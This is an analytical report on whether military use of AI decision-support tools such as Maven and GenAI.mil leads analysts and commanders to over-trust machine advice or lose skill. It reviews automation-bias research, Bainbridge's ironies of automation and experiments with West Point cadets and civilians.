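# Does reliance on AI weaken the judgement of military analysts and commanders?

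## What do analysts and commanders hand over to AI, and what is the worry?

Armed forces have long used machines to help people decide, such as bombsights, radar displays and computers that plot the track of an incoming aircraft. Over the past decade they have added artificial intelligence, much of it for work that comes before a decision, such as sifting reports, judging what an enemy is up to and comparing plans. Most of this software is a form of *decision-support system*, which gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. For example, a program might list ten suspected rocket launchers in order of priority and wait for an officer to pick one. The term does not cover autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no further human action.

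Public debate has mostly been about autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main policy on those weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption, which they think is false, that such systems preserve human judgement. It could be false in two ways. People may rely on these systems more than is warranted, and after years of relying on them, people may no longer be able to do the work alone.

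### The analyst, the commander and the staff between them

Intelligence analysts work from incomplete evidence. A satellite photograph shows fuel trucks at a railway siding, an intercepted call mentions a date, and an informant who was right last year but wrong in the spring says that the brigade is going home. From this evidence, the analyst might estimate with moderate confidence that the brigade will probably move forward within three days. The stated confidence matters as much as the forecast because readers need to know how much to rely on it. Most of the analyst's skill is not visible in the written estimate. It lies in deciding how much weight to give a doubtful source, seriously considering rival explanations before rejecting them, and noticing when an expected report has not arrived.

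No commander can read everything, so a staff does much of the reading. *The Machine Staff*, an article in War on the Rocks, explains that each staff section keeps a "running estimate", a constantly revised judgement of its own field. The commander uses these estimates to make decisions, usually sooner than anyone would like, and answers for the result. According to the same article, the Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present unrefined data without drawing a conclusion.

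The older tools are the baseline for judging what AI does to analysts, and they were not much help either. According to Lawfare, Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who later ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, worked in Afghanistan a few months after the September 11, 2001 attacks. He had the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and the links between them in PowerPoint diagrams.

### What the software now does

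Project Maven began in April 2017 as an attempt to apply machine learning to drone footage. It led to the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the software company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared and intercepted signals, from more than 150 sources according to Palantir's demonstrations. Image-recognition algorithms then mark what they detect. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. An analyst reviews the marked images, and the case moves on screen to the people who choose targets, with a software proposal for which weapon and munition to use. They pass it to the firing unit, and analysts can later file the damage assessment in the same system. According to Probasco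 (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), soldiers without Maven do all this by hand, with many openings for delay and error.

The number of people who work this way has grown fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had used it in its war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all of its commands. The Marines had already replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), and officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six,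 eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). These replacements may affect skill, because people no longer practise the old procedures in their routine work. The trend extends beyond the United States. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists comparable systems that Ukraine and Israel have.

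GenAI.mil is a much more general tool. It is a portal, opened by the Pentagon in December 2025, through which service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial chatbots, at first Google's Gemini and later xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The department counted a million users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By September 2026 a senior official put the total at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, with about half a million using it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, 2026). A headline from that same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), is inconsistent with that total, so the counts are only rough.

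People use the chatbots mostly for office work. OpenAI's list of uses, reproduced in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, includes summarising policy documents, drafting contract papers and internal reports, and some help with research and planning, all of it unclassified. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users liked the tool for memos, slides and award packages, though some doubted that it could do much more. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, writes that by June officials were boasting that they had used it to produce reports to Congress. None of this is targeting, and user counts measure exposure to the tool rather than dependence on it. But summarising and drafting make up a good part of an analyst's day, and the Pentagon plans to put the same class of models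 on its secret and top-secret networks.

The relevant tools for commanders and their planners generate *courses of action*, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. *The Machine Staff* describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software produced such plans in under a minute and 97 percent were viable, while human planners took roughly 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable. It also reports that a single vendor had cleaned and prepared the data beforehand and that the trial lasted two weeks. "Viable" meant that a plan respected limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, which computers check well, so the percentages are little evidence of whether a plan would survive an enemy who reacts. One of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

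Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how one system could combine these functions. Analysts ask for targets in an area, and the software uses intercepts, satellite images and local social media posts to produce a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, and the software offers a plan using aircraft already in the air, with a warning that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. The officers, one of them a lawyer, weigh the target's possible escape against the added risk to civilians. They still make a hard decision themselves, but they choose among options that the software has already selected and ordered.

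### Twenty people and two thousand

Writers on Maven often cite Probasco's study, which reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, reputedly the most efficient in American history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, whereas the older one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

The claim is hard to check. The corps developed and tested Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, without attributing quotations, and attended one exercise in June 2023. Her study deliberately leaves out the details of the system, and it gives no error rates, timings or definition of "matching". The two numbers may not even count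 the same thing, since 20 is the size of a cell and 2,000 sounds like it includes everyone who supported one. Tom's Hardware later wrote of a "2,000-person cell", which hides this possible difference.

If the claim is nonetheless roughly right, software now does much of the looking, sorting and cross-checking that people once did, and the people who remain have to judge its output quickly. Probasco wrote that Army leaders hope for a thousand decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. To meet that goal, a cell of 20 people, each deciding separately, would have 72 seconds per decision. Nobody reported whether the 20 judged better or worse than their predecessors.

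### The vocabulary

Researchers have names for the ways relying on AI can go well or badly. One example illustrates them: an analyst searches aerial images for missile launchers, using software that draws a box around each suspected launcher.

*Cognitive offloading* means handing part of a mental task to a tool or other external aid. The analyst does this by letting software tally the vehicles at forty sites, or by using a map with pins in it. There is nothing wrong with offloading in itself. *Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, so that its errors become the user's errors. The analyst shows this bias by treating a detector that is right seven times in ten as though it were always right. This can lead to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on the machine's wrong advice, as when the analyst reports a grain truck as a launcher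 because the detector put a box around it. An *omission error* is missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as a launcher under netting.

*Automation complacency* is checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes call for, usually after it has performed well for a while. An analyst who stops opening the original images after three weeks without a false box is complacent, even if the fourth week also goes well. The field uses these terms more loosely. For example, Kahn and colleagues count reduced monitoring and excessive offloading as signs of automation bias.

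People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting machine advice that is good enough to follow. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it. *Calibrated trust* lies between the two failures, rising and falling with the system's accuracy on the task at hand. Probasco found an example in the 18th Airborne Corps, where operators switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped.

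The remaining terms concern skill. *Assisted performance* is how well a person does a task with the AI, such as the share of launchers an analyst finds with the AI's boxes on the screen. *Unaided performance* is how well the same person does the same task without the AI, in this case on bare images. *Deskilling* is a lasting fall in unaided performance in someone who once had the skill. After three years of using the boxes, for example, an analyst with ten years' experience might find fewer launchers on bare images than before. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the work from the start, which is the risk for a lieutenant whose first posting already had the software.

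*Productive delegation* means leaving a task to a machine when the gain outweighs any loss of skill. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 fighter's catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably than even an elite pilot, and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

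### Deferring today, being less able tomorrow

Analysts and commanders may defer too much to a machine when making a particular decision, or they may suffer a lasting loss in their ability to judge without it. People who write about AI and judgement often confuse these two problems, but either can happen without the other.

An analyst who has used the launcher-detection software for one morning and passes on a false detection without looking is showing automation bias. The analyst's skills are unchanged, and the afternoon's work would be fine with the software switched off. Another analyst, who has used it for five years, might check every box it draws, catch its errors and trust it only as far as its record justifies. But because the software has always done the first search, this analyst may have lost the ability to scan a bare image for something that nobody has pointed out. Any such loss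 would not be visible in the daily record until the network failed.

Excessive deference and deskilling require different evidence. To detect excessive deference, an experimenter can spend an hour giving people some wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. To detect deskilling, someone has to remove the tool after months or years and compare people with their own earlier performance, or with similar people who never had the tool. The first kind of result therefore can't show whether people have lost skill. A clearer display of the software's error rate might correct excessive deference, but it would not restore a skill that has faded from lack of use. *The Machine Staff* makes the same distinction between officers who trust polished output that they cannot easily check and a staff that has lost the habit of planning without machines.

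### The worry, and the case for handing work over

Some of the people who voice the worry know the systems well. Probasco, whose study did much for Maven's reputation, published *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* in *Foreign Affairs* on August 20, 2026. According to CSET's notice, the essay examines how growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and human judgement as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. Training matters here because it is where officers first acquire their judgement.

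Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads NATO's transformation command, was more tentative. In an interview quoted in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, he said that with more use of AI "you will use your brain in a different way". He wanted people to stay able to criticise what the AI gives them, so that they are not "fooled by a sort of false presentation of things". He did not say that people would think less well, and being fooled is an error in the moment rather than a lasting loss of ability. The article goes further and warns that reliance can erode people's own ability to do a task. It also found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat settings told Defense One that, given the urgency, such safeguards might not be in place.

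In Just Security's *AI’s Hidden National Security Cost*, a former US deputy assistant secretary of defense makes the fullest case that relying on AI causes a lasting loss of skill. The official, who served from 2021 to 2024, could have thirteen meetings between eight and four, and read the papers for each while walking to it. Critical and analytical thinking were "the load-bearing walls of my job", and the official argues that people now use chatbots for this same kind of thinking. If they do so on low-stakes tasks, they lose practice and end up having to think for themselves only in a crisis. The argument is plausible, but the studies behind it are of civilian office workers, essay writers and doctors. Neither this essay nor the Defense One article cites a measurement of what military users can do once the AI is gone.

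The argument for handing work to AI is that attention is scarce and much of a headquarters' daily work does not deserve it. According to *The Machine Staff*, collecting data and assembling briefing slides take up a large share of staff hours but require no judgement. Kahn argues that, if all goes well, AI lets people leave technical and tactical detail to the system and spend more of their time on higher-level choices, such as whether a strike complies with the laws of war. She compares AI to earlier aids that took some burden off the operator, from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War to satellite-guided bombs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is less guarded, saying that AI in military systems will make people faster, more precise and better at deciding (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*).

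Kahn herself treats over-delegation as the chief danger, and even the former official in Just Security grants that some skills are ancillary and safe to hand over. The disagreement is therefore largely about which tasks are ancillary. The catapult launch is an easy case because it is a narrow physical task that a computer demonstrably does better. Estimating enemy intentions is a very different kind of task. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* objects to comparing AI with earlier weapons for a related reason: a guided missile carries out a decision that a person has already made, whereas AI in targeting helps form the decision.

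The optimistic view holds only if the time saved goes into judgement and the routine work can be separated from the judgement it feeds. The former military official in Defense One expected the time to go elsewhere, because in every conflict the demand for more targets grows as the first list runs out. The second condition is harder to meet. *The Machine Staff* predicts that officers will shift from building the analysis to questioning it, but at Nellis it took experienced operators to spot the hidden assumptions that made some of the machine's plans unworkable. Those operators presumably got their experience by building plans themselves.

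## How could a helpful tool weaken the judgement of its user?

Software that is usually right can still make its user a worse judge, and researchers have proposed five ways this could happen. People may stop checking a machine that is seldom wrong. Seeing its advice first may influence how they read the evidence. Skills they no longer use may fade. People who no longer form their own judgements also stop finding out how good their judgement is. Finally, the machine may handle the easy cases and leave people with rare, hard ones they have had no practice for.

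When users check a tool's output poorly, or let it colour how they read the evidence, their judgement suffers at the time. Fading skill and missing feedback would weaken their judgement lastingly, and being left with the hard cases has some of both effects. Most of the research behind these ideas concerns pilots, plant operators and doctors.

### People stop checking a machine that is usually right

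*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the people who oversee automated industrial plants, cites vigilance experiments which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge adds that making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

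An analyst in a headquarters is likely to be busy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments up to that time in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that automation complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and beginners showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey thought that automation bias depends on attention in a similar way. They found that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so a second officer looking at the same screen may not be much of a safeguard.

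Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, questioned the emphasis on multitasking. In the 40 papers they kept from a search of 890, they also found automation bias among people doing a single task. Typically the task was diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the machine's answer was hard to verify. That description fits intelligence analysis better than it fits work in a cockpit. However, they selected studies in which errors had occurred, so the review can suggest when the bias appears but not how common it is. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

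Lyell and Coiera suspected that mental workload was the underlying reason people under-check automation, but the evidence is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment on software that warns prescribers about unsafe drug orders. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on warnings that were wrong, but harder tasks and interruptions made no difference. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that suggests the opposite of a workload effect, in which people let a computer do most of the assigning when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. There is good reason to think that people under-check reliable machines, but less reason to think that a lighter workload would make them check more.

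These tools can still improve performance overall. When the prescribing software gave correct warnings, errors fell sharply. In *Automation bias*, a review centred on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) likewise report that most research finds people perform better overall with decision aids, though it often overlooks the new errors that the aids introduce.

### Why a sensible analyst might stop checking

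Suppose that an analyst receives 200 recommendations a week and needs five minutes to check each one against the original images. Checking them all takes 1,000 minutes, or 16 hours and 40 minutes. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, 20 recommendations are wrong, and the analyst finds one error for every 50 minutes of checking. If it is right 99 percent of the time, only two are wrong, and the analyst spends 500 minutes, or 8.3 hours, on finding each. (This assumes that a check always exposes an error, which is generous to the analyst.)

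Whether a recommendation is worth checking depends on how much time the analyst would lose by missing an error. Let $p$ be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, $c$ the minutes a check takes and $L$ the minutes lost if the analyst misses an error. A check saves time on average when $pL > c$. Suppose a check takes five minutes and a missed error leads to two hours of rework and awkward explanation. At 90 percent accuracy, a check prevents an average loss of 12 minutes, so the analyst should check everything. At 99 percent, it prevents an average loss of only 1.2 minutes, so the analyst can reasonably stop checking and spend the time on something else. An analyst who knows the error rate exactly could make this choice without being lazy or trusting the tool too much.

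The force faces a much larger $L$ than the analyst does. If one of those two errors puts a grain truck on a strike list, most of the loss falls on the people near the truck. Checking would be worth far more than 8.3 hours of an analyst's time, but the analyst would be spending those hours mostly to protect other people. The analyst is therefore complacent given what is at stake for the force, but not given what is at stake for them personally.

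Five hundred analysts who have each stopped checking the 99 percent system will together pass on 1,000 errors a week. If they used the 90 percent system and checked it perfectly, they would pass on none, so more errors get through with the more accurate software. The result depends on how well they check. An analyst who catches fewer than 18 of the 20 errors from the 90 percent system passes on more than two, and the force would then do better with the more accurate software and no checking.

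Relying on a figure like 99 percent is also dangerous because it describes accuracy under the conditions in which it was measured, and those can change. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that adversaries can learn and probe the limits of AI, as they do with other equipment. If an enemy's new camouflage cuts accuracy to 90 percent, an analyst who no longer checks will pass on 20 errors a week instead of two, and may not notice any change. Analysts across the force who use the same software are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas people working separately would make more varied mistakes.

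### Advice seen first can shape the reading

An analyst may study every image for the full five minutes and still be too easily persuaded by the tool's label. One reason is *anchoring*, the tendency of a person's judgement to stay close to the first figure or opinion they see. Someone who sees a box labelled "launcher" may examine the truck inside it for the features of a launcher, and could then take a long load under a tarpaulin as confirmation, which makes the check less independent than it appears.

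*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

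The comparison is strong because the same people gave both sets of ratings. But it compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap is the benefit of good advice. The product was also fictitious, and radiologists might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

The figures don't show whether anchoring was the cause either. The suggested rating might lead one radiologist to look for signs of cancer and believe they are there. Another might see nothing suspicious but trust the suggested rating over their own reading. Both would give the same wrong rating, but only the first would see the image differently because of the advice. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to record people's readings before showing them the advice.

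AI advice can also sway people who have already made a decision. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that incorrect AI prompts in radiology and pathology have led clinicians to reverse correct diagnoses. This limits how much it can help to have people decide before they see the advice, which is a popular remedy. The same paper proposes that a fluent recommendation, especially from a language model, makes users put less effort into working out an alternative. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats a similar idea, that confident prose makes automation bias more likely, as plausible but untested in the studies it identified.

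### Skills that people stop using

Up to this point, switching off the software would restore the user's judgement. Bainbridge's argument about disuse concerns what happens when it does not.

She begins with a plant operator who has to move a process to a new level, for example by raising the temperature of a vessel. An experienced operator makes as few adjustments as possible and the process settles smoothly, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. She wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine sense of how strongly to act and when. A former expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may therefore handle the controls like a novice. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction a minute earlier.

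Mental skill, in her account, is different, because how easily people retrieve knowledge depends on how often they use it. As an example, she asked readers to think of a subject they had passed a school exam in and not thought about since. On this view, a physical skill becomes less precise, while a mental one becomes harder to recall. An analyst out of practice might recognise the signs of a decoy missile battery at once when a colleague lists them, but fail to recall them when working alone.

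The distinction between manual and mental skills matters because the familiar worry about automation concerns pilots' manual flying, whereas nearly everything an intelligence analyst does is mental. Bainbridge's evidence that either kind of skill fades without practice is thin, though. The studies she cited compared novice and expert plant operators, and she inferred from the difference what an expert might lose. She gave no rate of decay, so an army can't use her argument to decide whether analysts need practice every month or every few years.

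Operators did not always accept the loss of practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. She wrote that one result of skill is that operators know they can take over if they have to.

### Judgements that never get a result

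Practice improves judgement only if people find out how they did. An analyst who gives a 70 percent chance that a brigade will move within three days learns on the fourth day whether it moved. One result is weak evidence of the analyst's accuracy, but after a hundred such forecasts the analyst can see whether about 70 of the moves took place. If the analyst adopts the software's 70 percent each time, the record measures the software's accuracy instead. The analyst can use it to decide how far to trust the software, but learns nothing about their own judgement because none of the forecasts were theirs.

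Bainbridge held that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on its effectiveness. She noted that people who control equipment by hand often see the result within seconds and correct their own errors. She cited examples of people making the same types of error when they set up and monitored automatic equipment without adequate feedback. Automation can also hide a growing fault. If an automatic controller keeps compensating for the fault, the readings look normal until it is beyond control.

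Military analysts have never had feedback as good as a plant operator's. It may take weeks to arrive, and it is lopsided, because a vehicle that the military strikes is much more likely to get a second look than one that an analyst dismisses. Relying on AI can therefore deprive an analyst of less feedback than it would a plant operator, but the loss would do the analyst more harm. That harm would continue after the analyst stopped using the software, because an analyst who had lost track of how reliable their own estimates were would need a new series of results to find out.

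A very clear display might cause a similar problem for beginners. Bainbridge took research on memory to suggest that people remember information better the more they have to think about what it means. She wondered how much operators would learn about a plant from a display they could take in without thinking. She presented this as speculation, but if she was right, such displays could be one cause of never-skilling.

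### The operator gets the rare hard cases

The chief irony in Bainbridge's paper is that engineers may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job, yet still leave the operator every task they can't think how to automate. These tasks include handling emergencies. When a person has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong and normal procedures may not work, so the person needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than before the system was automated.

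Checking a machine's decisions is also hard. Designers automate certain decisions because a computer makes them better than a person can, but they still ask a person to check them. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't follow its steps as it works and can judge only whether the answer looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. An officer who receives a target list compiled from 150 sources is in much the same position.

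Some of the handicap is temporary. Bainbridge described operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. This gave them predictions and decisions about the plant that they could use later, much like the running estimate that a military staff keeps. If software maintains the estimate and the network then fails, even a very good officer starts without a current picture of the situation. The officer can catch up within hours, if there is time, but can't make up for years without practice that quickly.

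Experienced staff can hide this problem for a long time. In 1983 the people monitoring automated plants were often former manual operators, and Bainbridge reported concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The machine at Nellis may likewise depend on the skills of the experienced planners who corrected its plans. If so, a successful trial with today's staff is weak evidence of how the software will work with officers who have never planned without it.

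Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. If an AI tool was very accurate, even an analyst who checked all its output would see few errors, and those few might be of an unfamiliar kind.

Bainbridge made her case mostly by argument, and the experiments she collected had mixed results. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, which was more complex. In another, pilots with an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal. She presumed this was because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they reported more planning, apparently because the autopilot had freed them to think.

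The pilots were describing their own thinking, which is weak evidence. Still, their accounts suggest that Kahn's hope of AI freeing commanders for higher-level choices may depend on which work the AI does. Software that handles the surrounding work, such as compiling supply figures during a crisis, may give commanders more time to think about the problem, but they may think about it less if the software also drafts the plan.

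A plant's process keeps moving while the operator hesitates, but an analyst can often go back to an image an hour later. Current AI also attempts many of the hard cases, such as proposing a whole course of action, so people might be left with too few cases of any kind rather than with only the difficult ones.

### Can moral judgement fade too?

Commanders also have to decide whether an attack is morally right, and their ability to do so may depend on practice too. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of this ability *moral deskilling*. Ringquist and Thompson apply the idea to commanders and their staffs, using Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what matters morally in a situation and choose well. Rules alone can't supply it, because no rule specifies in advance everything that might matter. People acquire it by deliberating and acting, much as they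 become brave by doing brave things.

On this argument, accepting recommendations without thought also forms a habit, because it is a repeated act. A commander who does this every day is practising deference, and so could lose practical wisdom even if every recommendation were correct and the software had reduced bias. Better results would not answer the objection, because it concerns the effect on the commander.

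Ringquist and Thompson worry more about people accepting AI's help without reflection than about the help itself. They do not oppose using AI, and they say that people who routinely ignore a tool that could improve their decisions may lack prudence. They do not measure moral skill. They discuss Israel's use of AI to speed up targeting in Gaza, but expressly decline to say whether the leaders involved lost any of their moral judgement.

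A defender of AI could reply that the software gives people more practice, and the two men partly concede this, writing that AI can "enable more iteration". An officer who compares six plans in an afternoon might face more choices between risk to soldiers and risk to civilians than one who spends the day on a single plan. The officer and the lawyer who weigh a larger blast radius against a target's escape are still exercising moral judgement, even if software found the aircraft and the bomb.

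The reply works only if handling a case counts as practice, and for Aristotle it counts only if the person deliberates. The Army's targeting goal implies 72 seconds per decision for a cell of 20, so an officer could get through a hundred cases in two hours. Another officer might spend the same two hours arguing over one strike with a lawyer and an intelligence analyst. Ringquist and Thompson's argument favours the second officer, but they give no evidence about which officer would judge the next case better. That would be harder to test than whether an analyst can still spot launchers in photographs, which has a right answer, because experienced commanders may disagree about whether a strike was justified.

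## Do military personnel trust machine advice too much in experiments?

Experiments with military personnel, or with tasks modelled on theirs, have produced conflicting results on whether people trust machine advice too much. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, Australian cadets decided no better or worse with an AI than without it, and Israeli personnel were wary of a machine's recommendations. But in an American laboratory, people usually changed their minds about who was an enemy when a robot gave a different answer, even though its advice was random.

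Much of the conflict between the results comes from differences in the tasks. In some experiments, participants could spot the machine's mistakes by looking carefully. In another they had no way to spot them, and other experiments used tasks with no right answer.

### Friend or enemy

In two of the experiments, participants decide whether a pictured aircraft is friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They complete five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft is hidden and they have seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of the timed rounds, an adviser then gives its own answer, and participants can keep or change theirs. The adviser is either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants read either that it has had extensive testing and training or that it is still in testing. Its advice is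 right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran this experiment with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. This would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 percent and fell to 16 percent at the top.

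The curve matches the researchers' prediction, but changing an answer is not the same as automation bias, because about half the advice was right and some of the people who followed it were correcting a mistake. Participants also had little skill at telling the aircraft apart. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, where guessing would give 2.5, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice. The decline at the high end of the curve is based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. Only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

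Another of their analyses comes closer to measuring calibrated trust. It looks at people who had done badly when practising and then, on the algorithm's advice, changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. About half of these changes were improvements among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 percent among those who knew most. Knowing about AI doesn't help people recognise wing tips, so those who knew most may have been paying more attention.

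Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to West Point cadets in May 2025. They contacted 529 cadets through a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course. They compared these cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture showed enough to determine the answer, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent) for civilians.

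The same paper also gives higher rates, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The lower figures are shares of all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. The higher figures cover only the trials with wrong advice, roughly half of the total, which is why they are about twice as large. They come from a regression, a statistical model that here adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They are the better guide to how often bad advice misled people. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, do not overlap.

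Even the higher figures may understate the gap between cadets and civilians. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets had more right answers to begin with. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the civilians. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice led the cadets to change about 11 percent of their right answers and the civilians about 35 percent. The estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing hidden.

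But the practice scores are also the best reason to doubt that military training explains the gap. The civilians did barely better than chance at a task the cadets had learned to do, and people who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of ability, so the adjustment probably accounted for only part of the difference in ability. The cadets may also have tried harder.

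The groups are also hard to compare because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In between, many people saw chatbots make mistakes, which could have lowered the cadets' trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues answer that recognising these aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, and that the average person has learned little about AI since 2022. But the first point is about people's ability to do the task, not their trust in AI. The two groups did have different opinions of AI, as more cadets disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the civilians.

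Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives this idea little support, since neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who followed wrong advice.

One result suggests that cadets adjust their trust to what they know about an adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Civilians changed theirs about equally often in the two cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. These rates are about half of those in the paper's summary tables, so the differences between them are more reliable than the rates themselves. The cadets' response was sensible, although in this experiment the tested adviser was wrong just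 as often as the other.

### Did the cadets really reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They count such rejections in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians', and call this algorithm aversion. If these figures did measure aversion to algorithms, it would be a much bigger problem than automation bias.

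According to the paper, the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis probably also includes trials in which the two agreed. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds in total, and AI advice came in about 44 percent of all rounds, so about 519 of the easier rounds would have included advice. The analysis has 516 trials, but keeping only the disagreements would have removed about half of the 519.

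If the 516 cases are all the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice was right in around 260 of them, and the analysis counts 229 as rejections. Cadets who were right 77 percent of the time would already have given the same answer as the AI in about 200 of those 260. In most of the supposed rejections, then, cadets had probably given the right answer, received matching advice and kept their answer. The paper concedes that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but on these counts it also cannot separate distrust from agreement with the AI.

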